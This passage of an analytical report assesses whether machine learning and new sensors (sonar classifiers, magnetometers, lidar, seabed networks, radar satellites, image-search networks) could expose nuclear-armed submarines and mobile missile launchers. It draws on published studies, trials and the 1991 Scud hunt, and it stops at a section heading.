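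Hashemi and colleagues describe three popular collections from the same Canadian site. DeepShip covers May 2016 to October 2018 and includes ships within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone. VTUAD covers June to November 2017 and adds background noise. Oceanship covers July 2020 to February 2021. VTUAD's dates fall entirely within DeepShip's, so a model trained on one and tested on the other might do well because the same ships appear in both. The most recent collection, *ONCship* (2026), is another large set for recognising ships.

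*From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* uses more than 30,000 clips from DeepShip's 265 vessels and 2,223 clips from ShipsEar. It uses 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. The ShipsEar test contains only 22 clips of background noise, so a model that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 13%. A test of this size can help researchers compare methods for telling ships apart, but it can hardly show whether any of those methods could search an empty sea without frequent false alarms.

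*Modulation Feature Enhancement* describes a more thorough procedure for ShipsEar's 90 recordings. The researchers divided the clips into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They also repeated each run with five random starting points. The classes are uneven, with 832 clips of passenger ships and 26 of pilot boats. A program that always answered "passenger ship" would be right about 38% of the time.

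Both studies probably assigned clips to training and test sets one by one. Almost every class splits in the same proportions, which would be hard to achieve with whole recordings. ShipsEar's 32 trawler clips total 160 seconds and could have come from a single recording. If clips from the same recording were in both sets, the scores may be inflated in the way Hashemi and colleagues demonstrated.

Even a perfect score on these collections would show only that a model can distinguish fairly loud ships close to a hydrophone. Missile submarines are much quieter, and their builders work to remove the tones that a classifier would use. Navies' own archives may be far more useful, so the public scores are a poor guide to what a navy can do and may overstate or understate it.

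### Active sonar

The searcher can also use active sonar, sending out a pulse of sound and listening for the echo. Quiet machinery does not protect a submarine against this, and Stefanick writes that active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter. Submarines can be coated to absorb the pulse. In principle, they can also measure the incoming sound and emit a matching wave that cancels part of the echo.

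Extra decibels add less range with active sonar than with passive sonar, because the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back. Under spherical spreading, a 6 dB gain multiplies the range by only 1.4, and doubling the range takes 12 dB. The pulse reaches the submarine after a one-way trip, so the submarine can usually detect the searcher long before the searcher detects it, and move away. A navy can hide its receivers by placing them far from the transmitter, but the pulse still warns the submarine.

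Machine learning can help distinguish submarine echoes from those of rocks, wrecks and fish. Seabed echoes can look similar from one pulse to the next, so the repeated false alarms described in the previous section are a particular problem in sonar.

### The US Navy's trial of SensorMAX

In July 2026 the US Navy tested a machine learning system called SensorMAX off Hawaii, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2026), described the trial in a news release. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which sent their recordings to SensorMAX, and the software helped the crews identify an "undersea threat". A crew could manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with the older equipment.

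The crew could also receive model updates during the flight. When someone identified a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Each retraining took less than five minutes.

*US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) attributes these figures to Lockheed Martin, so the article does not independently confirm them. Lockheed Martin also claims that the exercise "proves" the system can detect and track threats faster and more effectively than traditional methods. The company published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or range to support this, and it has invested its own money in the technology.

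The only measure of speed comes from an earlier test against a standard training target. In Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Lockheed Martin engineer Richard Whitfield said his team had expected to save about five minutes in the initial detection phase but saved seven and a half. He called this a possible "game changer" and considered the system ready for real operations.

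In seven and a half minutes, a submarine travelling at 5 knots moves about 1.2 kilometres. The benefit of saving that time depends on how long the crew would otherwise have taken. In the previous section's lost-contact model, starting the search after 52 and a half minutes instead of an hour would raise an attack submarine's best chance of finding the target again from 52% to 57%. If the search would otherwise have started after six hours, the same saving would make almost no difference.

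Fast retraining is useful because a navy may have no recordings of a new submarine. But someone has to detect and identify the submarine before its sound can be labelled, so retraining helps more with finding a submarine again, or helping other crews find it, than with the first detection. From a few minutes of sound from one submarine at one speed, the model could also learn that day's conditions as if they were part of the submarine's sound. If the operators labelled a freighter as a submarine, the update would spread their mistake to every aircraft that received it.

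If each of eight buoys could detect a submarine 2 kilometres away, together they would cover about 100 square kilometres, which is small compared with a missile submarine's patrol area. Covering 3 million square kilometres at once would take 30,000 such groups. A helicopter could be more useful if another sensor had already roughly located the submarine, but near Russia or China it would have to operate within reach of their air defences.

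### China's claim of 95% success

A Chinese study from August 2025 has attracted more attention than the SensorMAX trial. Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led the study, which appeared in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Chen covered it in the South China Morning Post article *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. The study describes a system that combines data from sonobuoys, other underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the sea's temperature and salt content. The system estimates where the submarine is and recommends what the searchers should do next.

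DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located the target in about 95% of computer-simulated cases. According to heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, it located and tracked the submarine that often, including when the submarine zigzagged, lay still or released decoys. Chen describes the remaining 5% as the submarine's chance of escaping detection and attack.

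These accounts describe different results. Heise also gives 5% as the chance of survival once the system has located the submarine. If 95% of submarines were located and 5% of those survived, almost 10% would survive overall. A navy would also need to know the size of the simulated search area and how loud the submarine was, because either could change the result completely.

According to Black and Kaushal, the study assumed that the simulated submarine had to pass through layers of connected active and passive sensors that were already in place. They say the system would presumably also need a lot of data on how the target sounds. In their view, the study supports the idea of using AI with a dense network of sensors but does not show that China has such a system. Paul Schmitt, a professor affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful.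 He considered a fully networked system optimistic for now because the underwater environment is so complex and submarines keep improving too.

A dense sensor network is most practical near the Chinese coast and in narrow passages. There it would mostly threaten American attack submarines, which are the main danger to China's missile submarines. If it worked, it could therefore make China's second-strike capability safer. American missile submarines can stay in the open ocean, where China would have to install and defend sensors over a far larger area.

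Asianet Newsable's *AI breakthrough helps China detect real submarines* covers another Chinese study, which claims a 92.2% success rate in telling submarines from decoys. That is a different task, because it begins after a sensor has picked something up.

### How large the gain might be

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Eli Sanchez, 2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *International Security*, compares several technologies that might expose missile submarines. Sanchez finds that, of these, only AI applied to passive sonar processing can improve detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

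The sonar equation helps explain why a real gain in detection could still fail to transform the search. Under spherical spreading, a detector needs a gain of 20 dB to increase its range tenfold, which means its software would have to detect a signal one hundredth as strong relative to the noise. Under cylindrical spreading, it would need 10 dB, or a signal one tenth as strong. A gain of 3 dB would make any navy's search noticeably quicker but would leave most of a large ocean unsearched.

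Stefanick similarly argues that signal processing cannot generally make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, and that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines. One of the collisions he cites, between the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant in 2009, is consistent with very short detection ranges, although one accident is weak evidence of how submarines perform on average.

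Warming seas may shorten detection ranges further. *Climate Change and Military Power* reports simulations comparing the climate of 1970–1999 with the one projected for 2070–2099. In the simulations, detection became significantly harder in the Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea. Transmission loss also rose moderately in the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. It did not rise significantly in the South China Sea, where analysts believe some of China's missile submarines patrol.

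Quieting may not keep pace with better processing indefinitely, though. Stefanick notes that once a submarine is quiet enough compared with the sea, further work on its machinery brings little tactical benefit. Builders could then do less to offset later gains in processing. He expects new submarine designs to reduce detection range only slightly over the next 20 years, so even a modest improvement in software could matter by the end of that period.

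Its effect would also differ between countries. Stefanick considers the American Ohio class probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and the United States is replacing them with an even less detectable class. Russia's newest missile submarines may be close to American levels of quietness. China's are probably the most exposed, since Black and Kaushal expect even the next generation to remain noisier than Western ones. Some Chinese submarines may patrol in shallow water, where sound can spread more nearly cylindrically, so each decibel gained adds more detection range. But shallow seabeds also absorb and scatter sound, and busy shipping adds background noise.

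Missile submarines can use the same software to avoid their hunters. Stefanick writes that a missile submarine depends on its own arrays and signal processing to evade a quiet attack submarine. If both crews gained 3 dB and sound spread spherically, each could detect the other from 1.4 times as far away. With equally good sonar, the crew of the quieter submarine would still hear the other first.

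## Other ocean sensors and the claim that the seas will become transparent

Submarines leave traces besides sound. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, its movement disturbs the water, and the reactor releases heat. For about a decade, a growing number of analysts have argued that sensors for such traces, together with drones and machine learning, will make the oceans "transparent". The Guardian describes frequent announcements about submarine detection, most of them from China and many of them speculative.

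People use "transparent" for claims of different strength. Hardly anyone would dispute that new sensors will sometimes reveal a missile submarine, since the US Navy followed Soviet ones with older sensors. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the more ambitious claim that sensors will cover the ocean finely enough to detect large objects such as submarines. A splendid first strike needs even more, because the attacker has to keep track of the whole fleet at once.

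### Magnetic detection

A magnetometer measures the strength of a magnetic field. An aircraft flying low over the sea can use one to detect the distortion that a submarine's hull makes in the Earth's field. Navies call this distortion a magnetic anomaly. Water barely weakens it, and a submarine cannot reduce it by slowing down.

The anomaly fades with the cube of the distance, however. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT undergraduate thesis, estimates the maximum range as

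d = (μ₀m / 2πB)^(1/3)

Here *m* is the submarine's magnetic strength, *B* is the weakest anomaly the detector can pick out, and μ₀ is a physical constant. A detector ten times as sensitive therefore reaches only 2.2 times as far. The table applies the formula to a large missile submarine with an *m* of a million ampere square metres, roughly Coy's figure for the new American Columbia class. The last column does not account for the submarine's depth or any overlap between sensors.

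| Weakest anomaly the detector can pick out | Range | Sensors needed to cover 3 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 nanotesla | 1.2 km | 660,000 |
| 0.01 nanotesla | 2.7 km | 130,000 |
| 0.001 nanotesla | 5.8 km | 28,000 |
| 0.0001 nanotesla | 12.6 km | 6,000 |

The top row matches the 1,200-metre range that the manufacturer CAE claims for its current detector. An aircraft carrying this detector at an altitude of 300 metres and a speed of 300 kilometres per hour, searching for a submarine 150 metres down, would sweep a strip about 2.2 kilometres wide. It would need about 4,500 flying hours to cover 3 million square kilometres once. The detector is therefore more useful for pinpointing a submarine that another sensor has roughly located than for searching large areas.

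A quantum magnetometer measures a magnetic field by its effect on the quantum states of atoms, electrons or superconducting circuits. CAE's detector, which uses helium atoms, is already one. Hospitals use even more sensitive ones to measure fields of about 0.0001 nanotesla from the brain. At sea, the instrument's own sensitivity rarely limits detection. Detectors of CAE's type have internal noise of about 0.001 nanotesla or less, so they should detect a submarine from well beyond 1.2 kilometres, unless CAE based that figure on a much smaller submarine. The difficulty is distinguishing a submarine's magnetic anomaly from the effects of rocks, other metal objects and natural changes in the Earth's field. Coy cites a study of an airborne detector that still showed random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla after noise suppression, a hundred times the brain signal.

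Machine learning could help by learning the background pattern and subtracting it. A tenfold cut in the remaining noise would move the detector from the second row of the table to the third. Research seems to be at an early stage. A blog post, *CIA’s TERRIFYING "Ghost Murmur" Weapon in Iran EXPLAINED* (2026), reports that the US Navy awarded a $1 million contract in February 2025 for MAGNETO, an AI system to classify submarines from magnetic data. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* is more optimistic, and argues that machine learning can turn faint signals from combined quantum and ordinary sensors into tracks good enough for targeting. Its evidence consists of first trials, such as the Royal Navy's test of quantum magnetometers on small submerged objects.

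Navies can also make submarines less magnetic. They already run hulls through facilities that remove built-up magnetism. Coy suggests that they could also add electrical coils to cancel more of the field, or build with less magnetic materials, as the Soviet Union did with titanium. QED-C's *Quantum Sensing and National Security* finds that the evidence does not support claims that quantum magnetometers will make the ocean transparent, though they may have niche uses at short range or in shallow water. QED-C is an industry consortium with an incentive to promote quantum sensors, which makes its scepticism more persuasive.

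### Wakes, heat and lasers

Satellites and aircraft can search much faster than a magnetometer if the submarine leaves a mark they can detect. A moving submarine pushes water aside, and some of the disturbance may reach the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from a moving platform and works at night and through cloud, can detect this as a change in the sea's roughness. Stefanick accepts that this works in certain conditions but finds no evidence that it works reliably in the open ocean against missile submarines moving slowly at great depth.

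The surface waves a submarine makes depend strongly on its depth and speed. The longest waves that travel along with it have a length λ of 2πU²/g, where *U* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At depth *z*, the submarine produces these waves at about e^(−2πz/λ) times the strength it would near the surface. At 20 knots the waves are 68 metres long, and a submarine 100 metres down produces about a ten-thousandth of the effect it would have near the surface. At 5 knots they are only 4 metres long, and the effect from that depth is too small to measure.

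Submarines can also set off internal waves, which travel along the boundary between warm upper water and colder water below. These can reach the surface as weak currents that bunch up the ripples. But tides flowing over underwater hills make internal waves too, so a radar that could detect them would produce many false alarms. A model trained on images of the sea above submarines in known positions might be able to tell the two kinds of wave apart. A navy can easily collect such images for its own submarines, but would struggle to do so for an enemy's. A captain who knows when a radar satellite will pass can slow down or dive beforehand. According to Stefanick, nobody has demonstrated a sensor in space that detects submarines well enough, with few enough false alarms and frequent enough passes, to track them.

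Heat is even harder to detect from above. If a submarine moving at 5 knots released 20 megawatts of heat into a wake as wide as its 13-metre hull, the water would warm by only about 0.014°C. In a sea that gets 0.05°C warmer with each metre towards the surface, that wake would rise about 30 centimetres and then stop, because the water around it would be just as warm. Infrared cameras detect heat only at the sea's surface, and cloud blocks their view. A shallow submarine's wake can stir cooler water upwards and leave a faint streak on the surface. Machine learning could help to pick out that streak, but not heat that stays below.

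Lasers could detect the hull itself. Lidar sends out pulses of light and times their reflections. At sea it uses blue-green light, which water absorbs least, but the light still fades exponentially on the way down and again on the way back. If it loses 3% of its strength per metre, which is plausible for clear ocean water, absorption cuts the reflection from a submarine at 100 metres to about one part in 400. At 200 metres it is one part in 160,000. A laser ten times as powerful, or a model that could recognise a reflection one tenth as strong, would reach only 38 metres deeper. Near a coast, where light may fade five times as fast, the same improvement would add less than 8 metres.

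Bradbury and colleagues mention a Chinese project to find submarines as deep as 500 metres with a laser on a satellite. If the water absorbs 3% of the light per metre, absorption alone would leave about one part in ten trillion after the trip down and back. Sanchez concludes in a seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, that lidar and sensors in space would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. In Sanchez's view, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they do not address what currently limits detection.

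### Sensors on the seabed and on drones

If no sensor has a long range, a navy can try to use many of them. Seabed arrays can get power and a fast connection through cables to the shore, which makes them suitable for guarding a passage. The Miyako Strait, which connects the seas near China with the Philippine Sea, is about 250 kilometres wide. Thirteen sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres, could form a line across it, whereas covering 3 million square kilometres would take nearly 10,000 of the same sensors. But a line detects only the submarines that cross it, and a missile submarine that stays in its bastion may never do so. The cables are also vulnerable. Stefanick cites a 2021 report of unexplained cuts to the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network.

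Drones can go where there are no cables, but they must carry their own energy. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A drone whose battery could drive it for 30 days at 2 knots would last about two days at 5 knots. At 20 knots, which nuclear-armed submarines can reach, it would last less than an hour, even if its sensors used no power. Stefanick therefore thinks drones are unlikely to be able to trail missile submarines covertly within the next decade or two.

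Drones could instead wait for a submarine to pass. One stationary drone with passive sonar generally cannot work out a submarine's course, so several drones would have to share their sonar data. Radio hardly works underwater, but drones can send messages by sound, which carries little data and may reveal their position, or surface and use a satellite. Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, points out that underwater autonomy depends on several technologies whose uneven progress limits what drones can currently do (Ifri 2026).

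Machine learning could improve communication more than it improves any of the sensors above. Sending a recording with 16,000 two-byte measurements per second takes 256,000 bits per second. A drone that analysed the recording on board could send a contact report of perhaps a thousand bits and stay silent the rest of the time. But the people ashore would then have no recording to check, so they would find it harder to weed out the drone's false alarms.

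A tracking device attached to a submarine would, in theory, make searching for it unnecessary. Stefanick calls this tagging and considers it very unlikely. Someone would have to reach the submarine in or near its own port, where its owner has the advantage, and robots that inspect hulls could find the tag. A signal strong enough for a distant enemy to receive would also be strong enough for the submarine's own side to notice.

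### What Britain and China have built

Britain is about to try a network of this kind. Schuler's *UK Launches ‘Atlantic Net’ to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (2026) describes a £90 million investment that the Ministry of Defence announced in November 2026. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, will help develop and run a network of underwater sensors and uncrewed vessels in the North Atlantic. AI will analyse the data, and the results will go to warships and attack submarines. Atlantic Net is the first operational phase of a larger programme called Atlantic Bastion.

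None of this shows yet how well the network can find a submarine. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, expects it to start operating in 2027, and the published claims about it come from the ministry and the contractor. Its £90 million budget comes to only £30 per square kilometre across 3 million square kilometres, so the network will probably concentrate on particular passages and cable routes. It does not obviously threaten Russia's second-strike capability, because Russia's bastions probably lie elsewhere. One stated purpose of Atlantic Bastion is to help protect Britain's missile submarines.

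China's plans are much larger. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that the Chinese armed forces are building across the western Pacific under the name Transparent Ocean. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces near Vladivostok linked their communications and shared data in real time on the sea and the positions of ships and aircraft. For Graham and Singer, the exercise gave a first look at the automated "kill web" that China intends to extend over several seas. A kill web is a network that connects sensors directly to weapons.

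The exercise is good evidence that the two navies can exchange data, but weak evidence that they can find a quiet submarine whose captain is trying to avoid them, especially as the boast that submarines would have nowhere to hide came from Chinese state media. The satellite laser was a long-term development project when Bradbury and colleagues wrote about it in 2020. China is spending heavily, though. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told a US congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

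### The Australian forecast for the 2050s

Bradbury and colleagues make the most detailed case that the oceans will become transparent. They met for a two-day workshop at the Australian National University in May 2019 to judge whether science and technology would bring this about by the 2050s. Because nobody can predict particular inventions that far ahead, they considered broad fields such as computing, batteries, underwater communication and new kinds of sensor.

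They used Intelfuze, a program made for intelligence analysts. For each field, the group defined two possible outcomes, such as batteries being able or unable to power a dense network of sensors, and gave each a starting probability of 50%. They then estimated how likely success in one field was to cause success in another. Fields that had advanced rapidly, such as computing, mostly received 90%, and fields that had advanced steadily, such as batteries, received 75%. They also added opinions from published work, rating those in peer-reviewed papers 95% reliable and those in think-tank reports and technical magazines 85% reliable. Intelfuze combined all this into a probability that the oceans will become transparent and a separate measure of how certain that probability is.

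The result was "likely" (about 75%) in most circumstances and "very likely" (about 90%) from some perspectives. During the Cold War, Western navies made their submarines some orders of magnitude harder to detect, at least by sound. Bradbury and colleagues, however, judge that by the 2050s new ways of hiding will only lower the probability of detection from "very likely" to "likely". Their concern is plausible because a future network would search for magnetic, thermal, chemical and biological traces as well as sound, and a submarine would have to hide all of them.

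Their numbers deserve less confidence than their reasoning, because the group's own judgements largely determined the result. They gave a successful sensor network a 90% chance of making the oceans transparent, but successful hiding technology only a 75% chance of preventing it. The model's structure also affects the result. If transparency required four separate breakthroughs, in communications, batteries, drones and sensors, each with an independent 75% chance, the chance of getting all four would be 32%. Bradbury and colleagues acknowledge that their method is subjective and prefer words to numbers for that reason. According to their foreword, the naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the same research project a year earlier, concluded that missile submarines were likely to become less vulnerable.

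### Why others expect the sea to stay opaque

Stefanick argues that an attacker would have to keep tracking submarines through a crisis or a conventional war that could last months, while the other side jammed its signals, set out decoys and attacked its sensors. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

He also argues that better sensors help the defender more, because a state can install and maintain them more easily near home than off an enemy's coast. The longer an attack submarine searches a bastion, the more likely it is to meet one of the defender's sensors. If both kinds of encounter happen at random, the chance that the defender makes the first detection is a/(a + b), where *a* is the rate at which its sensors find hunters and *b* is the rate at which the hunter finds missile submarines. Suppose the hunter would take 60 days on average to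 find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 20 to find the hunter. The defender then makes the first detection 75% of the time, and doubling the number of sensors raises this to 86%. Bryan Clark, a former Pentagon official, seems to take the danger to hunters seriously. "Stealth alone won't be enough," he told The Washington Times (2023), saying that American submarines would need the help of noisy uncrewed systems to succeed in enemy waters.

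In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026), Bruce Jones and David G. Victor reach a similar conclusion about AI. They accept that the AI revolution is real but hold that, "for now", the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven kill webs, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Stefanick also works at Brookings, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

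### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute disappears once the questions are set side by side.

| Work | What it asks | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury and colleagues | Will sensors be able to detect submarines in most of the ocean? | To the 2050s | Structured expert judgement |
| Stefanick | Can a navy find and keep tracking a fleet of missile submarines? | Next 20 years and beyond | Search theory and naval operations |
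| Sanchez | Can new technology expose missile submarines to a disarming strike? | Coming decades | Rough physical estimates for each sensor |
| Brookings | Will AI make the seas transparent? | "For now" | Limits set by physics |

Detecting submarines could become common by the 2050s even if no navy can follow a whole fleet. Bradbury and colleagues would then be largely right, and so would Stefanick.

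Researchers still disagree about sensors that have not been invented. Bradbury and colleagues think sensors based on new science are very likely to advance ocean sensing, and AI could bring them sooner by speeding up research. Sanchez assesses technologies that people can already describe, and the estimated limits on these are hard to overcome because no algorithm changes how fast a magnetic anomaly or a beam of light fades in water. But these estimates cannot rule out a sensor nobody has thought of. The Belfer Center's online summary of the Sanchez article also limits its conclusion to "currently survivable" forces, which may not include China's louder submarines.

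The two sides also disagree about geography. Bradbury and colleagues expect narrow passages to lose importance as the whole ocean becomes easier to search. Stefanick expects distance from home to keep mattering, because someone has to install, power and defend the sensors. Atlantic Net and the Chinese network fit his view better so far, since both governments are starting in waters near home or near allies.

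Stefanick's argument is weaker for small fleets. Britain guarantees only one missile submarine at sea at any time. If an enemy had a 50% chance of keeping track of any given submarine, it would have only a 3% chance of keeping track of all five in a larger fleet, but a 50% chance of keeping track of Britain's one. Britain could therefore lose its second-strike capability even if the ocean remained largely opaque.

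## Searching for mobile missile launchers

Sensors reach much further over land than in the sea, and a satellite hundreds of kilometres up can photograph a missile launcher parked in the open. Launcher crews therefore rely on cover, movement and the many ordinary lorries that look similar from above.

### How launchers hide

Launchers in garrison are hardly hidden. In January 2024, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a table of Chinese missile brigades that gives the coordinates of their bases to four decimal places, or roughly 10 metres.

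Outside the garrison, the crew uses whatever cover is available nearby. *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018), a Reuters report, mentions North Korean missiles that can be hidden in tunnels, forests and caves. Nets and trees block a camera's view, though some radars can penetrate leaves. Rock blocks both cameras and radar. The crew also makes short moves between hiding places.

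A launcher needs to spend very little time in the open. Suppose it spends two hours a day outside and the rest in a tunnel, and radar satellites photograph the area six times a day at random moments. Each image has about an 8% chance of showing the launcher, and at least one of the six will show it on about four days in ten. If 50 launchers behaved this way, images of every hiding area taken at the same moment would show about four of them. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew that knew their schedule could be photographed even less often by moving between passes.

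Nobody knows how well a country could hide its entire mobile missile force. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations. No country has therefore tested its dispersal plans at full scale, and no adversary has been able to record a full dispersal.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

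The best-known wartime search for mobile launchers took place in the 1991 Gulf War, before modern machine learning. Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles, all with conventional warheads, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition had many advantages in its search, including control of the air and open desert across much of the launch area.

Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen reviewed the results in the *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (1993), part of a study that the US Air Force commissioned. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The survey found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of what the aircrews hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on their sensors.

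Finding a launcher in time was as hard as recognising it. William Rosenau of the RAND Corporation writes in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001) that patrolling aircrews sighted launchers 42 times but could locate them well enough to release weapons only eight times. Crews often knew roughly where to look because a Scud launch produced a bright flame, but the launcher had usually gone by the time they arrived.

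The hunt may still have slowed Iraq's launches. Iraq fired almost five missiles a day in the first week and about one and a half a day after that, perhaps because its crews had to spend more time hiding. Slowing launches would be useful against conventional missiles, but it falls far short of a splendid first strike.

Fetter and Sankaran also argue that a nuclear first strike would leave no time for the kind of software fixes that engineers made in the same war. The American Patriot missile defence system failed at first because Iraq's missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused its tracking software. Engineers had to make eleven software changes before the system worked.

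### What satellites, aircraft and radio receivers can detect

An ordinary camera in orbit needs daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that land is visible to such cameras about 30% of the time on average. Using 2021 weather data, they also find that four American submarine and bomber bases were all visible at once for only 64 hours that year, or 0.7% of the time. They conclude that even continuous photography from space would not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

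Radar avoids both limits. Synthetic aperture radar can show parked vehicles, while ground moving target indication (GMTI) detects moving ones by the slight change in frequency of the radar waves they reflect. The Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 used GMTI to detect cars travelling at only 8 kilometres per hour. GMTI cannot detect a launcher that has stopped, and neither method can detect one inside a tunnel.

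Radar aircraft such as the American JSTARS, which first deployed in 1991, can watch a whole battlefield. But they cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences could shoot them down in a war. Satellites avoid both problems, but they need more power or larger antennas because they operate much further from the ground.

For a long time, continuous radar coverage from space was too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The system could have imaged a given place 20–40% of the time, showing details as small as 1 metre. It would have cost $33–46 billion to build and about as much again to run for 20 years. Raising the coverage to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each extra one.

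Small satellites can reduce these costs, but by less than their price suggests. Fetter and Sankaran describe the Finnish company ICEYE, which had launched 18 radar satellites that each weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million. Their best images show details as small as 0.25 metres. Each satellite can image only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study, so a country would need about 8,800 of them to cover as much ground as the 88 large ones. They would cost $44–88 billion before launch, compared with roughly $88 billion for the large satellites. Small satellites are much better value for a country that only needs to watch a few garrisons and roads.

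The company Planet plans to add camera satellites until it can photograph a given spot up to 30 times a day. That would cut the average gap between pictures from four hours to 48 minutes. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres per hour could still cover 32 kilometres in that time.

Radio transmissions may also reveal a launcher's location. If several satellites pick up the same transmission, the searcher can calculate where it came from. This helps only if the crew transmits and the searcher can tell its signals from others. Crews can reduce the risk by sending very short bursts, changing frequency or using telephone lines.

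### How a computer searches satellite images

These satellites produce far more images than people can examine. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri showed that a neural network could do much of this work. They used one to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for sites from which air-defence units fire missiles at aircraft. Such a site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post.

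The software first divided the area into about 19.6 million small, overlapping images, so that a site cut in half by one image might appear whole in the next. A neural network then scored each image for how much it looked like a missile site. The researchers had trained it on fewer than 100 Chinese sites, along with images of similar land without a site, taken 5 kilometres north, south, east and west of each missile site. They also rotated and mirrored the training images to produce more examples.

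About 9,300 images scored high enough to count as detections. Because a real site is usually detected in several overlapping images, the software grouped nearby detections and ranked the groups by their combined scores. This left about 2,100 candidates, covering 0.15% of the land.

Four people with no experience of analysing satellite images then checked the candidates, taking 42 minutes on average, or 1.2 seconds per candidate. This was 81 times as fast as searching the whole area by eye, which implies that the search by eye took about 57 hours. The two methods were about equally accurate, with an F1 score of around 90%. This score combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that are real. SpaceNews pointed out that North Korea, at about 120,000 square kilometres, is only slightly larger than the study area.

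An intelligence agency could then point a sharper sensor at the best candidates. Radar satellites are well suited to this because they can scan a large area coarsely and then hold their beam on one spot for a detailed image. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, tried a version of this with stored images. They repeated the Chinese search with a newer network, which produced only 354 candidates. They then examined each candidate in images twice as sharp, using separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles.

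Combining these results removed more than 85% of the errors, leaving perhaps 50 false candidates. The system still found all 16 known sites, which is impressive for a search of this size, but 16 is a small sample. A system that missed 17% of sites would still have a 5% chance of finding all 16.

A later Missouri thesis, *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects*, extended the work to construction sites and engineering vehicles. These are all small academic projects that used commercial images, and the networks in the first two are six to nine years old. Intelligence agencies probably have better software and certainly have better images, so the experiments are more useful for showing how such a search works than for judging its current limits.

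### Why fixed sites are easier to find than vehicles

The Missouri researchers searched for fixed sites in a basemap, a mosaic of archived pictures. If a picture of an air-defence site was several months old, the launch pads were probably still there. An equally old picture of a lorry would be little help in locating it now.

Marcum and colleagues could not rely on seeing vehicles even at the sites because, they note, air-defence units regularly move their launch vehicles to other sites or keep them in nearby buildings. They therefore identified sites, including some with no launchers in view, by permanent features such as the ring of pads, which a nuclear missile launcher in a forest does not have.

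False alarms are also a much greater problem in a search for single vehicles. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors in an area of 10,000 square kilometres. Their own launch-vehicle detector had a lower error rate, wrongly reporting a vehicle in about 0.6% of the test images that had none, but they used it only at places the first search had picked out. Each of its images covered a square 32 metres wide, so covering the whole study area would take about 88 million images and, at the same error rate, produce more than 500,000 false reports. Grouping and ranking would remove some of these, but parked lorries would still be hard to tell from launchers.

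A small team without secret sources could find China's new missile silos because the silos stayed in place during the search. Open-source researchers found 320 of them in 2021. According to an article from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Hans Kristensen had earlier noticed a short video of a military exercise in Chinese state media. He used it to find a missile training area of 1,000 square kilometres, where builders were working on new kinds of silo under inflatable domes.

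Machine learning can narrow the search for mobile launchers by starting from fixed sites. Software could monitor every known garrison for open doors or a departing convoy, then list the tunnels and side roads within reach. It could check a few hundred such places far more often than a whole country. This works best while the launchers follow familiar routines, and a country that feared an attack would have good reason to change them.

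### The Pentagon's secret programme

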